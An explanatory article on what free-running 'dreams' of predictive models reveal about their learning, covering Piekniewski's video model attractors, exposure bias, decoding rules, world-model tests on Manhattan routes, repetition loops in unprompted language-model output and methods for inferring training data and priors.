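# A predictive model's own generated sequences ("dreams") as a test of what it has learned, and why they fall into loops

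## What is a model's dream?

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in the beginning of a sequence, such as video frames, words or temperature readings, and computes what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers run it on many real sequences and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions come close to what actually followed. The large language models behind chatbots start out as predictors of this kind, as do some systems that generate video or forecast the weather.

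A trained predictive model can also generate a sequence by taking its own outputs as its next inputs, with no further data from outside. Researchers often call this sequence a dream. For example, a model that predicts the next frame can use that prediction as input to predict the frame after it, and can repeat this indefinitely.

Dreams interest researchers as evidence of what a model has learned. Apart from the opening, the model's weights produce the whole sequence, so if a ball in a dream rolls behind a box and comes out on the other side, the model has probably learned something about how balls behave. Many dreams also break down after a long enough run, and either stop changing or repeat the same few sentences or movements. Filip Piekniewski, a machine-vision researcher, posted a small experiment on his blog in December 2016 that shows both the evidence of learning and the breakdown.

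### A model that predicts video

Piekniewski and his colleagues at Brain Corporation, a robotics company in San Diego, built a system called the Predictive Vision Model, or PVM. Its paper and code came out in July 2016, with a short announcement, *pvm is out* (2016). His later post, *Predictive Vision in a nutshell* (2016), starts from the practical problem that nobody has equations of motion for the values a camera records. A program can still learn to associate the current picture with the one a moment later, and that approximation may be good enough for many purposes.

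A single network for the whole picture would grow too large, so PVM cuts each frame into tiles and gives each tile a small network, called a unit. Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network*, used frames of 96 by 96 pixels and tiles of 6 by 6. That makes 256 units, each with 108 numbers to predict (36 pixels in three colours). A unit compresses its input into 49 values, the outputs of a narrow middle layer of artificial neurons, and predicts from those values alone, so it must keep the features that help prediction and drop the rest. It also passes the 49 values to its neighbours and up to a coarser layer of units, which predict the compressed values of the layer below in the same way. The top layer, the sixth, is a single unit that covers the whole scene. Upper units also send their values back down.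 The unit for an empty patch of floor can therefore use information about a ball rolling towards it from the next patch.

In symbols, let P(t) be the pixel values of one tile at time t, and C the values that arrive from other units. The unit computes

H(t) = σ(W₁ · [P(t), extras, C])

P*(t+1) = σ(W₂ · H(t))

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, H(t) is the narrow middle layer, and P*(t+1) is the prediction. The extras are a running average of the tile, its change since the last frame, and the unit's previous error. When the real next frame arrives, the unit compares it with the prediction, adjusts its weights slightly to shrink the difference, and makes its next prediction from the real frame. Nobody has to label the data, because the next frame is the correct answer.

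The one-step error is the difference between a single prediction made from real data and what came next. Teacher forcing is training in which the model makes every prediction from real preceding data, never from its own output, as a teacher might correct each line of a pupil's sum before the pupil starts the next.

### The red curb

In the December post, *Recurrent dreams and filling in*, Piekniewski describes a "dream" mode that replaces the next camera frame with the model's prediction of it. Running a model this way, with each prediction fed back as the next input, is called free running. The seed is the data that a model receives before it runs free, in this case the real camera frames.

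Piekniewski switched the mode on while the model was partway through a video. In one group of animations, the picture changes for a while and then settles on a red curb, after which the model keeps predicting the same red curb. He wrote that the dreams usually ended in such a state, though some in the post go on much longer. He did not report how many dreams ended this way or how many steps they took, and he did not investigate why the model settled on the curb rather than another part of the video.

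He called the curb an attracting point of the model's dynamics, a standard term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. The simplest attractor is a fixed point, which is a single state. If F is one step of free running and s is the complete state of the model, a fixed point satisfies F(s) = s. A cycle attractor is a set of states that the system visits repeatedly in the same order, returning to s after k steps. The complete state of PVM includes both the picture and the compressed values circulating between its units. Those values matter a good deal, since the predictions became much worse when Piekniewski froze the weights and cut the sideways and downward connections.

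Because of the circulating values, a model that starts to dream in the middle of a moving scene still carries traces of the motion, and may only be continuing it. Piekniewski had been reading about a system by Carl Vondrick, Hamed Pirsiavash and Antonio Torralba that put motion into still pictures. It generated the static background and the moving object separately, which he thought was unnatural. Robohub's *generating predictive videos using deep learning* contrasted it with earlier systems that built up a scene frame by frame, as PVM does. To see what PVM would do with a still picture, he showed it a single frame for about 100 steps, long enough to erase any trace of recent motion. When he then switched it to dream mode, the picture began to move.

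That result shows that the network was not just copying its input. Copying would have predicted the next frame fairly well, since neighbouring video frames look nearly alike, but a network that did so would have stayed on the still picture for ever. The model may still have replayed movement from memory, because the test frames came from the training video, where each had been followed by a particular stretch of movement. Piekniewski himself called these toy examples, though he added that an arbitrary starting frame gives sequences that look similar.

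He trained a very small PVM, for about seven million steps, on one fairly short video, and he described the results as "mainly illustrative" and "by no means a full blown scientific study". The curb is an attractor of that particular model with that video. He still argued that any well-functioning predictor should have no such end points, because every prediction after one is useless, and he suggested unlearning them by running the training rule in reverse.

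A few months later, Piekniewski's slides for a talk, *Predictive Vision Model* (2017), showed a dream next to the actual video, with a third panel for the difference between the two. This comparison is informative only near the beginning of a dream, because when several futures are possible, a dream can show a reasonable one and still differ from what the camera recorded. For longer dreams, researchers look at long-run statistics, which are properties of the whole sequence, such as how often each state occurs.

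### Why training and dreaming differ

PVM learned from real frames and then had to run on its own predictions. Nearly every model that dreams has made the same switch, because training on real data is faster. A model can in principle also train in free-running mode, on its own predictions, but early in training these are poor, and each one becomes the input for the next. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains that the errors accumulate and slow learning, while a model under teacher forcing, which always receives the correct input, converges noticeably faster. However, such a model has never had to work from slightly wrong inputs, so small disturbances can disrupt its predictions. Researchers call this weakness exposure bias.

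*Professor Forcing* (2016) uses training to reduce the difference between how a network runs on real data and how it runs on its own output. It adds a second network, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the two modes. The first network trains until its outputs and internal activity look the same in both.

The computer scientist Alex Graves had already described the underlying problem in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next. A network that predicts only from its last few inputs has little chance of recovering from a mistake if those inputs were its own predictions. Graves thought the danger was greatest with continuous values such as pen positions, where a prediction easily drifts away from anything in the training data. Others had proposed adding noise to the predictions before feeding them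 back, to make the network more robust to surprising inputs. Graves preferred a longer memory, which lets the network use earlier inputs when recent ones don't help it predict.

### Dreams made of text

Graves also wrote in his 2013 paper that a network generating a sequence treats its own inventions as though they were real data, "much like a person dreaming". His main example was text. He trained a network of about 21 million weights on 96 million bytes of Wikipedia, one byte at a time, and then used it to generate new text.

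The four-page sample has commas and full stops at about the right rhythm, headings, bulleted lists, web addresses that don't exist and invented names such as "Lochroom River". It makes no sense beyond the level of short phrases. But the network mostly closed the brackets and quotation marks it had opened, and Graves took this as a clear sign of memory, since nothing in the words between the marks indicates that a closing mark is due. The sample also mentioned missiles often, because the last complete article before he stored the weights was about intercontinental ballistic missiles. The dream therefore reflected the order of the training data as well as its content, and it would lead a reader to overestimate how much of Wikipedia is about weapons.

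PVM computes a single next picture, whereas a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are the units into which the model's designers divide text, such as words, pieces of words, or, in Graves's case, single characters. Something outside the network then has to pick one of the possible tokens. This step matters for everything about loops, because the rule for picking shapes the dream as much as the weights do.

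The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same continuation. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. Temperature, written T, adjusts them by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. T = 1 changes nothing, higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance, and lower values favor the likely ones, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches zero. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and keeps the ratios among them unchanged.

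Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the" and gives four candidates the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows are calculated from that row.

| Rule | mat | floor | sofa | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| T = 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| T = 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

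Graves used a setting similar to temperature in a network that generated handwriting by predicting the next movement of a pen. The setting, called bias, narrows the spread of the predictions. A bias of zero leaves them unchanged, and as the bias grows, the network gets closer to producing only the most likely movement. Graves wanted legible samples, and the bias helped because neat handwriting is more predictable than untidy handwriting.

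A toy predictor shows how greedy decoding can produce a cycle attractor. Suppose it predicts each word from the previous word alone, and the most probable word after "the" is "cat", after "cat" is "sat", after "sat" is "on", and after "on" is "the". Starting from "the", it writes "the cat sat on the cat sat on" without end. If "sat" is also the most probable word after "dog", a text that begins with "dog" enters the same loop at its second word. Random sampling would eventually leave the loop, provided other words have some probability. Real language models use far more than one word of context, so repeating a word does not by itself put them in a loop.

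The seed of a text dream is the opening that the user supplies, which can be almost empty. Graves's networks began every sequence with an input of zeros, so the first prediction used no information about the sequence. He also tried what he called priming. He gave a handwriting network a real sample of someone's writing, and it continued in that writer's style. Priming worked better with samples from the training data than with new ones, which is a reason to check whether a seed was in the training data.

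### The metaphor and its neighbours

Researchers were using the vocabulary of sleep before Graves's paper. In the mid-1990s Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues in Toronto trained networks with two sets of connections, one that turned an image into an internal description and one that turned a description back into an image. In what they called the sleep phase, they switched off the first set and ran the network from the top down. They called the resulting images fantasies, unbiased samples of the network's model of the world. After training on handwritten digits, the fantasies looked very much like real digits. They were not dreams in the present sense, because no image served as the input for the next. Graves applied the comparison to sequences. In the abstract of his talk *Generating Sequences with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), he called generating sequential data "the closest computers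 get to dreaming" and expected digital dreams to help future AI systems simulate and predict their surroundings.

The best-known computer dreams are of a different kind. In June 2015, three Google engineers published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), with pictures in which dogs, birds and eyes seem to grow out of clouds and landscapes. The method, soon known as DeepDream, starts with an image and a network that recognises objects. Google Research's *DeepDream*, written for people who want to try the code, explains that the user picks a layer of the network and the program changes the image to strengthen whatever that layer responds to. If a cloud looks faintly like a bird, the program makes it more like one, the network responds more strongly, and after several rounds a detailed bird appears. Artnet News' *Google’s Artificial Brain Creates Its Own Artworks and They Are Freaky*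 quoted the engineers' summary: "whatever you see there, I want more of it!" This is also a feedback loop, which may be why people confuse DeepDream with a predictive model's dreams. But DeepDream doesn't predict what comes next, and its successive images are stages in editing one picture, so they can show what a network responds to but not how a scene would develop.

Dreaming is also different from training new models on generated data. Graves's slides *Generating Sequences with Recurrent Neural Networks* list creating synthetic training data and understanding the data as separate reasons for generating sequences. During a dream the weights stay fixed, and any errors develop from one step to the next within a single run. When developers train a new model on an old model's output, errors pass into the new weights and can build up over generations of models, even if no single output falls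 into a loop. Some systems combine the two. For example, an agent can learn to act inside the dreams of a world model, which predicts how an environment changes, often in response to actions, but the learning is still a separate step that follows the dream.

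## What can a dream show that a prediction score cannot?

Developers usually score a predictive model by its one-step error on real data held out of training. For language models the common score is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. These tests don't measure how well the model predicts when its input is its own earlier output.

### Drawing from the whole distribution

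The case for using dreams as evidence rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model computes each factor on the right. If a program draws every token from the matching factor, it produces each sequence with the probability the model assigns to it. A dream made this way is a fair sample from the model's distribution. If texts about chess have 2% of the model's probability, about 2% of its dreams will be about chess. There are too many possible texts to calculate that share by adding up their probabilities, but a few thousand dreams give a good estimate.

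*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule to defend teacher forcing. The logarithms of the one-step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so training on single steps also brings the model's distribution over whole sequences closer to that of the data. If the model's one-step predictions were perfect, its dreams would have the same distribution as the data.

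The argument holds only for plain sampling at T = 1. A greedy dream, which takes the most likely word at each step, may not even be the model's most probable sequence. Suppose a model opens a story with "Yesterday" 60% of the time and "Once" 40% of the time. "Yesterday" has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those stories has a probability of 6%. "Once" is followed by "upon a time" 90% of the time, so that opening has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding still picks "Yesterday" and produces a 6% story. Lowering the temperature pushes dreams toward the greedy result.

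Top-p sampling removes some possibilities altogether, such as "sofa" in the earlier example of the cat, and it excludes a larger share of dreams as they get longer. If it keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, it could have produced only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the 50-token dreams the model generates without it. Anyone reporting on a model's dreams therefore has to state the decoding rule. Piekniewski's PVM has no such rule, and its dream is a single path rather than a random sample.

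### Small errors that add up

A predictor trained on sensor readings of a steady oscillation, such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum, might get everything right except that it shrinks the amplitude by 1% at each step. Its one-step error would be 1% of the amplitude, and on a graph its predictions would lie almost on top of the measurements. In free running, the predictor takes its own output as input, so the shrinkage compounds. After 500 steps the pendulum in the dream would have practically stopped, with an amplitude of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its original value.

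A second predictor keeps the amplitude but runs ahead by a hundredth of a radian (about half a degree) per step. Its one-step error is also 1% of the amplitude. After 500 steps it is about four-fifths of a cycle ahead, so most of its individual values are wrong, but the pendulum still swings as widely as before. The two predictors have the same score, but anyone who compares their dreams can see that only the first has lost the oscillation.

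A similar calculation applies to tasks with right and wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself. Its probability of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At p = 99%, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9%, about 690. Raising the per-step score by less than one percentage point therefore makes the error-free run about ten times as long.

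### Routes through Manhattan

For most real data, nobody has the correct model to compare a dream against. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a case where they had one, the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They used records of New York taxi rides to create routes, each written as a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths, another from 31 million paths that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

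All three models did very well by the usual measures. Given part of a real route, they predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. They also generated whole routes by greedy decoding between pairs of places they had not seen in training, and 96% to 99% of these routes were valid. The first model found the shortest path 97% of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence of what a model has learned, though. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

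Their own tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about rule-governed systems, under which two situations count as different only if some series of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That series may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference. The compression test takes two routes that have reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

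The last three columns of the table come from another test. While a model generated a route, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. They always left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
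|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The compression score is strict. For each pair of routes, the test draws 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any token in any continuation has a probability below 1% after the other route. A model can therefore score 10% even if it treats most continuations alike after either route.

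In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues had a model write 6,400 routes between random pairs of places and used a program to reconstruct the map that these routes implied. The method was lenient, since the program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. About 20% of that model's routes were invalid, so the map might only have reflected scattered errors. To check, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate and reconstructed that map too. It was much closer to the real Manhattan, which means that the model's errors were not just random noise added to a correct map.

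The implications of the strange map are less clear. It came from the model that handled detours best, still writing valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The models that collapsed had trained only on efficient routes, which included no recoveries from wrong turns. Their failure may come from a bad map, unfamiliar inputs, or both.

The results were similar in Othello. A model trained on championship games produced 100% valid games on its own, but only 5% when random legal moves replaced a tenth of its moves. A model trained on synthetic games still produced 97% valid games with the same replacements. In both domains, models trained on more varied sequences were less affected.

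### What is present and what is missing

If a feature appears in a dream, the model can produce it. This alone is weak evidence that the model has learned it, because the random Connect 4 program also produces long stretches of legal play. The evidence is stronger when the feature would be unlikely by chance and appears in many dreams with different seeds.

The absence of something from a set of dreams is harder to interpret than its presence. Something that occurs in one dream in 1,000 will be missing from a set of 100 dreams about 90% of the time. A model may also be good at a topic it rarely writes about.

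*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a clear example of an ability that free running does not reveal. Language models often left errors in their own output uncorrected, but corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error also prompted some corrections. Someone who read only the uncorrected output would have concluded that the models could not recognise the errors.

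### Do late dreams still reflect what the model learned?

Exposure bias is the main reason to distrust the later part of a dream. After the first mistakes, the output may show how the model handles inputs unlike its training data rather than what it learned.

A common version of the worry is that if each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 100, that is 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent, and a transformer uses all its earlier output at each step. This dependence could reduce later errors if the model compensates for a mistake, or increase them if it builds on the mistake.

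Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that a language model's errors increase when it continues from its own output. If a model's average error per step on real text is ε, theory puts its total error over T steps of generation between Tε, if earlier mistakes don't affect later steps, and T²ε in the worst case. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 50 tokens of Wikipedia and had it extend the text to a total of up to 512 tokens. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. It was 61% higher under greedy decoding, and 39% higher under plain sampling, than it would have been if earlier mistakes had no effect on later steps.

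Perplexity barely reflected this growth in error. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real text, but only 0.40 with the error per token when the model continued from its own output. One weakness of the study is that it judged correctness by a second GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia, which may itself be unreliable on strange text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found a similar widening gap in a newer image-and-text model, measured against the larger model used to train it.

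*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021), the published version of the 2019 study, is the main reply. If a model's own text harms what it writes next, replacing that text with real text should help. To test this, the researchers gave a transformer either a real passage or one of its own, between 20 and 100 tokens long, and compared the next 20 tokens. Real text improved standard measures of quality and diversity by about 1% at most, and the benefit barely grew with the length of the passage. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations an average of 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 generated ones.

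The researchers also replaced 30% of the tokens in the passages with random ones. This lowered the quality of the continuation by around 10%, but the drop shrank as the model went on writing. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts exposure bias. Their comparison can also be used to check any dream. If a model does the same odd thing after 100 real tokens as after 100 of its own, accumulated error is probably not the cause.

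The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He et al. used random sampling and short texts, while Arora et al. looked at texts several times longer and found the largest excess when decoding involved no randomness. The quality scores in He et al. also compare only short runs of words with real text, so they would miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

Later work finds that errors of content do persist. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers and checked the claims. After a fabrication, the model's uncertainty about its next token fell by half within a single token, so the prose soon looked normal again. But the next claim was more likely to be unsupported than a claim that followed a sound one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model of one family and 1.71 times as likely in a model about thirteen times larger. The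 larger model still did better overall. After a sound claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, against 74% for the small model, which implies rates of roughly 50% and 80% after a fabrication.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's earlier claim to test whether it caused the later errors. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Whether the replacement was true made no detectable difference, so the later errors seem to have depended on the specific mistake rather than on the mere presence of a false claim. The models never corrected themselves in the 111 original answers.

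Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past errors from that of length. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They judged each addition separately, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. The more wrong totals they inserted into the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect with a correct record but less accurate with a faulty one. Wrong totals did not have this effect on versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer to their old answers when they reasoned, which may be why.

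Models also often recover from errors when they get information from outside. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents that operated websites and office programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. An agent that types into the wrong box gets the result on the next screen, while a model generating a dream gets only its own output.

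## What do language models write when given almost no prompt?

A seed limits what a dream can be about. If a user opens with a sentence about chess, the model will mostly write about chess. When the seed has almost no content, the topic has to come from the model, so a large collection of such dreams shows which topics the model tends towards.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts written with almost no prompt by 16 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek and Qwen from China. All 16 models have public weights, so the researchers could run them without the hidden instructions a company might add to its own service.

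The prompts were 36 seeds that name no subject, six in each of six styles. Examples are "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "Shall we explore something?" and "This article presents", and a few seeds are just a punctuation mark. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, each from a randomly chosen seed, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

Chat programs normally put a user's message inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Kwon and Zou left the template out. With the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." often replies with a question about what the user would like to think about. The template also makes the output more uniform. When the researchers prompted 14 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were a river or a weaver. Without the template, the answers also included a mirror, an architect, a currency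 and a shadow.

Leaving out the template doesn't undo a model's training as an assistant, though. None of the 16 was a base model (one trained only to predict text), so the dreams reflect both that training and whatever came after it.

### Each family has its own topics

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, labelled the topic of every text. Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel a sample of 32,768 texts, whose labels matched the originals for 75% and 72% of the sample. Many of the disagreements were reasonable, such as labelling a text medicine rather than biology, and the main topics of each family were much the same whichever model labelled the texts.

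| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

The texts covered 123 topics with at least 50 examples each, including archaeology, cooking and fashion. GPT-OSS was the most specialised family, with 27.1% of its texts on programming and 24.6% on mathematics. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), followed by psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions with answer options, and Kwon and Zou suspect that it trained on a lot of them. DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the other families did (4.6%), though it wrote about programming and mathematics four times as often. One of its religious texts strings together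 verses from Matthew and Hebrews.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the difficulty of 31,732 texts on programming and mathematics. GPT-OSS tended to write about algorithm design at the level of a university course or programming contest, while Llama and Qwen mostly wrote about ordinary Python. Under the grading instructions, every contest or interview problem counted as expert, so the last column of the table partly measures how often a model family writes in that format. With a Gemini model as the grader, the gap was smaller, but GPT-OSS still scored highest.

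### What the loops contained

In 6.8% of the dreams, the text fell into a loop. Kwon and Zou call a passage degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appears at least five times in a row and the repetition makes up at least 5% of the text. More than 96% of these loops continued until the token limit, even though the model was sampling tokens at random.

Researchers often discard texts that loop. Kwon and Zou cut off the loops before labelling the topics, but they also studied them separately, because the loops differed too much between model families to look like random slips. DeepSeek looped in 1.9% of its texts and Qwen in 10.3%. DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters on average, and those of Qwen and GPT-OSS after more than 6,000, so a study of short texts would have missed many of them.

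The repeated phrases also differed in length, averaging 42 characters in GPT-OSS and 250 in Qwen. GPT-OSS's were mostly formatting, such as the marks that open and close a block of code. Stock phrases of a helpful assistant, such as "let me know" and "feel free to", appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but in 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Among the loops with these phrases, two-thirds of Qwen's contained emojis and none of GPT-OSS's did. Nobody was talking to these models, so the phrases are probably left over from their training as assistants.

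Some loops can expose personal data. Llama repeated links to personal social media accounts. Most of the links that Kwon and Zou found were invalid, but one text contained Facebook and Instagram addresses that worked when the researchers checked in January 2026. A developer who deleted the loops before checking for personal data would have missed these addresses. DeepSeek repeated a mathematics problem and its solution, laid out as a conversation between "human" and "gpt". The text alone doesn't show whether the model copied this from its training data or invented it in a familiar format.

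### Reading the training data from a blank page

GPT-OSS's tendency to write about technical subjects fits its training data, which OpenAI describes in *gpt oss*, its document on the models, as text with "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". If dreams reliably reflect training data, they could also help show what other models were trained on when their developers disclose nothing.

The most neutral seed is the token that separates one document from the next in training. A model that receives only this token has to start a new document, which it was trained to do many times. The probabilities of all the documents it could write from there make up its unconditioned distribution. If the model had learned its data perfectly, samples drawn with these probabilities would contain each kind of document in about the same proportion as the training set.

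Greedy decoding from an almost empty prompt gives one text per model, so models can be compared quickly. In 2023, four OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003 and code-cushman-001, wrote nearly the same file of Java code when started this way, while the older text-davinci-001 wrote sports news. The most likely explanation is that the four models shared some training data or descended from a common model. In 2024, the base version of Llama 3 wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question, which suggests that Meta included exam-style exercises in its training data.

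However, a greedy dream also misses some of what a model has learned, because it is only one of an enormous number of documents the model could write. OpenHermes, a variant of Mistral trained on a public set of instructions, code and mathematics, wrote an article about building a birdhouse. Google's Gemma only repeated its start token.

Sampling many texts works better. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise which source a text came from, then applied it to random texts generated by a model trained on a mixture of sources. The proportions it found reflected the mixture. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a similar estimate. Such a classifier can count only the sources it was trained to recognise,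 and it is less accurate when those sources are similar. Mansour and Heckel's was right 98% of the time with six sources as distinct as GitHub and Wikipedia, but only 75% with three filtered collections of web pages.

The order of training can distort the result much more. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran several base models from the start-of-document token and searched their complete training data for matches. One of them, DFM Decoder, began as a model trained on 2 trillion tokens of English text. Its developers then trained it on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. Danish made up only about 1% of its total training data, but without a prompt the model wrote mostly Danish. Like Graves's missiles, this reflects what the model saw last. When seeded with a single common English word, it produced the English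 material again.

The long passages that these models copied word for word were mostly licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the data. Barmina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours common text, so part of this pattern may come from the decoding rule.

Plain sampling isn't completely faithful to the training data either. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three open models the first three to five tokens of training passages and compared the models' next two to four tokens with the real ones. Their measure, which can be read as the effective number of different continuations, was 8% to 12% lower for the models than for the data under plain sampling and about a third lower under greedy decoding. Such short continuations don't show how large the loss is for whole topics, but the result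 suggests that rare kinds of text will be scarcer in dreams than in the data.

### Feeding answers back as evidence

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) introduces a way to measure what a model expects about a particular matter, such as how long people live, which a count of topics can't show. These expectations are the model's prior, in this case the probabilities it would give to different lifespans before it knew anything about a given man. The method uses each of the model's answers as the evidence for its next one. The learning is "in-context" because only the prompt changes and the weights stay fixed.

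One chain about men's lifespans, with invented numbers, could go like this:

1. A program draws a starting age at random from 1 to 150, say 130.
2. It asks GPT-4 what age a random 130-year-old man might reach, and GPT-4 answers 132.
3. The program draws a new age at random from 1 to 132, say 47. This imitates meeting the man at a random point in his life.
4. It asks the same question about a 47-year-old, and GPT-4 answers 79. The next age comes from the range 1 to 79, and so on.

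Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each at T = 1 and treated the 100 final answers as a sample from the prior. They estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two rounds, after which the impossible starting age no longer had any influence. The procedure is not quite a dream, because an outside program makes a random draw between each answer and the next question. But the draw adds no information about how long people live, so after the first few rounds that information can come only from the model.

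To see why the chain should settle on the prior, let h be the lifespan and d the current age. A model that reasons by Bayes' rule gives each lifespan the probability

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

where p(h) is the prior and p(d | h) is the chance of meeting a man at age d if he lives to h. Suppose that the answers in one round already follow p(h). The program draws an age from p(d | h), so lifespans and ages together follow p(d | h) · p(h). If the model now draws a new lifespan from p(h | d), the new answers follow p(h) again. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and chains that start elsewhere move towards it. Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling.

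A small example is a model that expects 25% of men to live to 60 and 75% to live to 80. A man older than 60 must be in the second group. For any age up to 60, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 4/13 to a lifespan of 60 and 9/13 to a lifespan of 80. If every chain starts with the answer 60, the share of chains giving that answer falls to 31% after one round and 25.4% after two, then approaches 25%.

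The argument assumes that the model samples its answers from p(h | d), with the same prior every time, rather than always giving the most probable value. The program must draw the evidence by the same rule that the model assumes. The chain must be able to reach every possible answer and must run for long enough. If the model in the example always gave its most probable answer, it would answer 80 whatever the man's age, and the chain would wrongly suggest that the model predicts every man will reach 80.

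The method comes from research on people. Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from data the previous one produced, converges to their shared prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which chains of people settled on straight, rising lines within four generations, whatever pattern they started from.

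GPT-4's most common answers matched those of earlier human chains for lifespans, baking times, film earnings and several other quantities. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about how long pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the priors could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about cause and effect. The priors predicted these answers slightly better than a flat prior did, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

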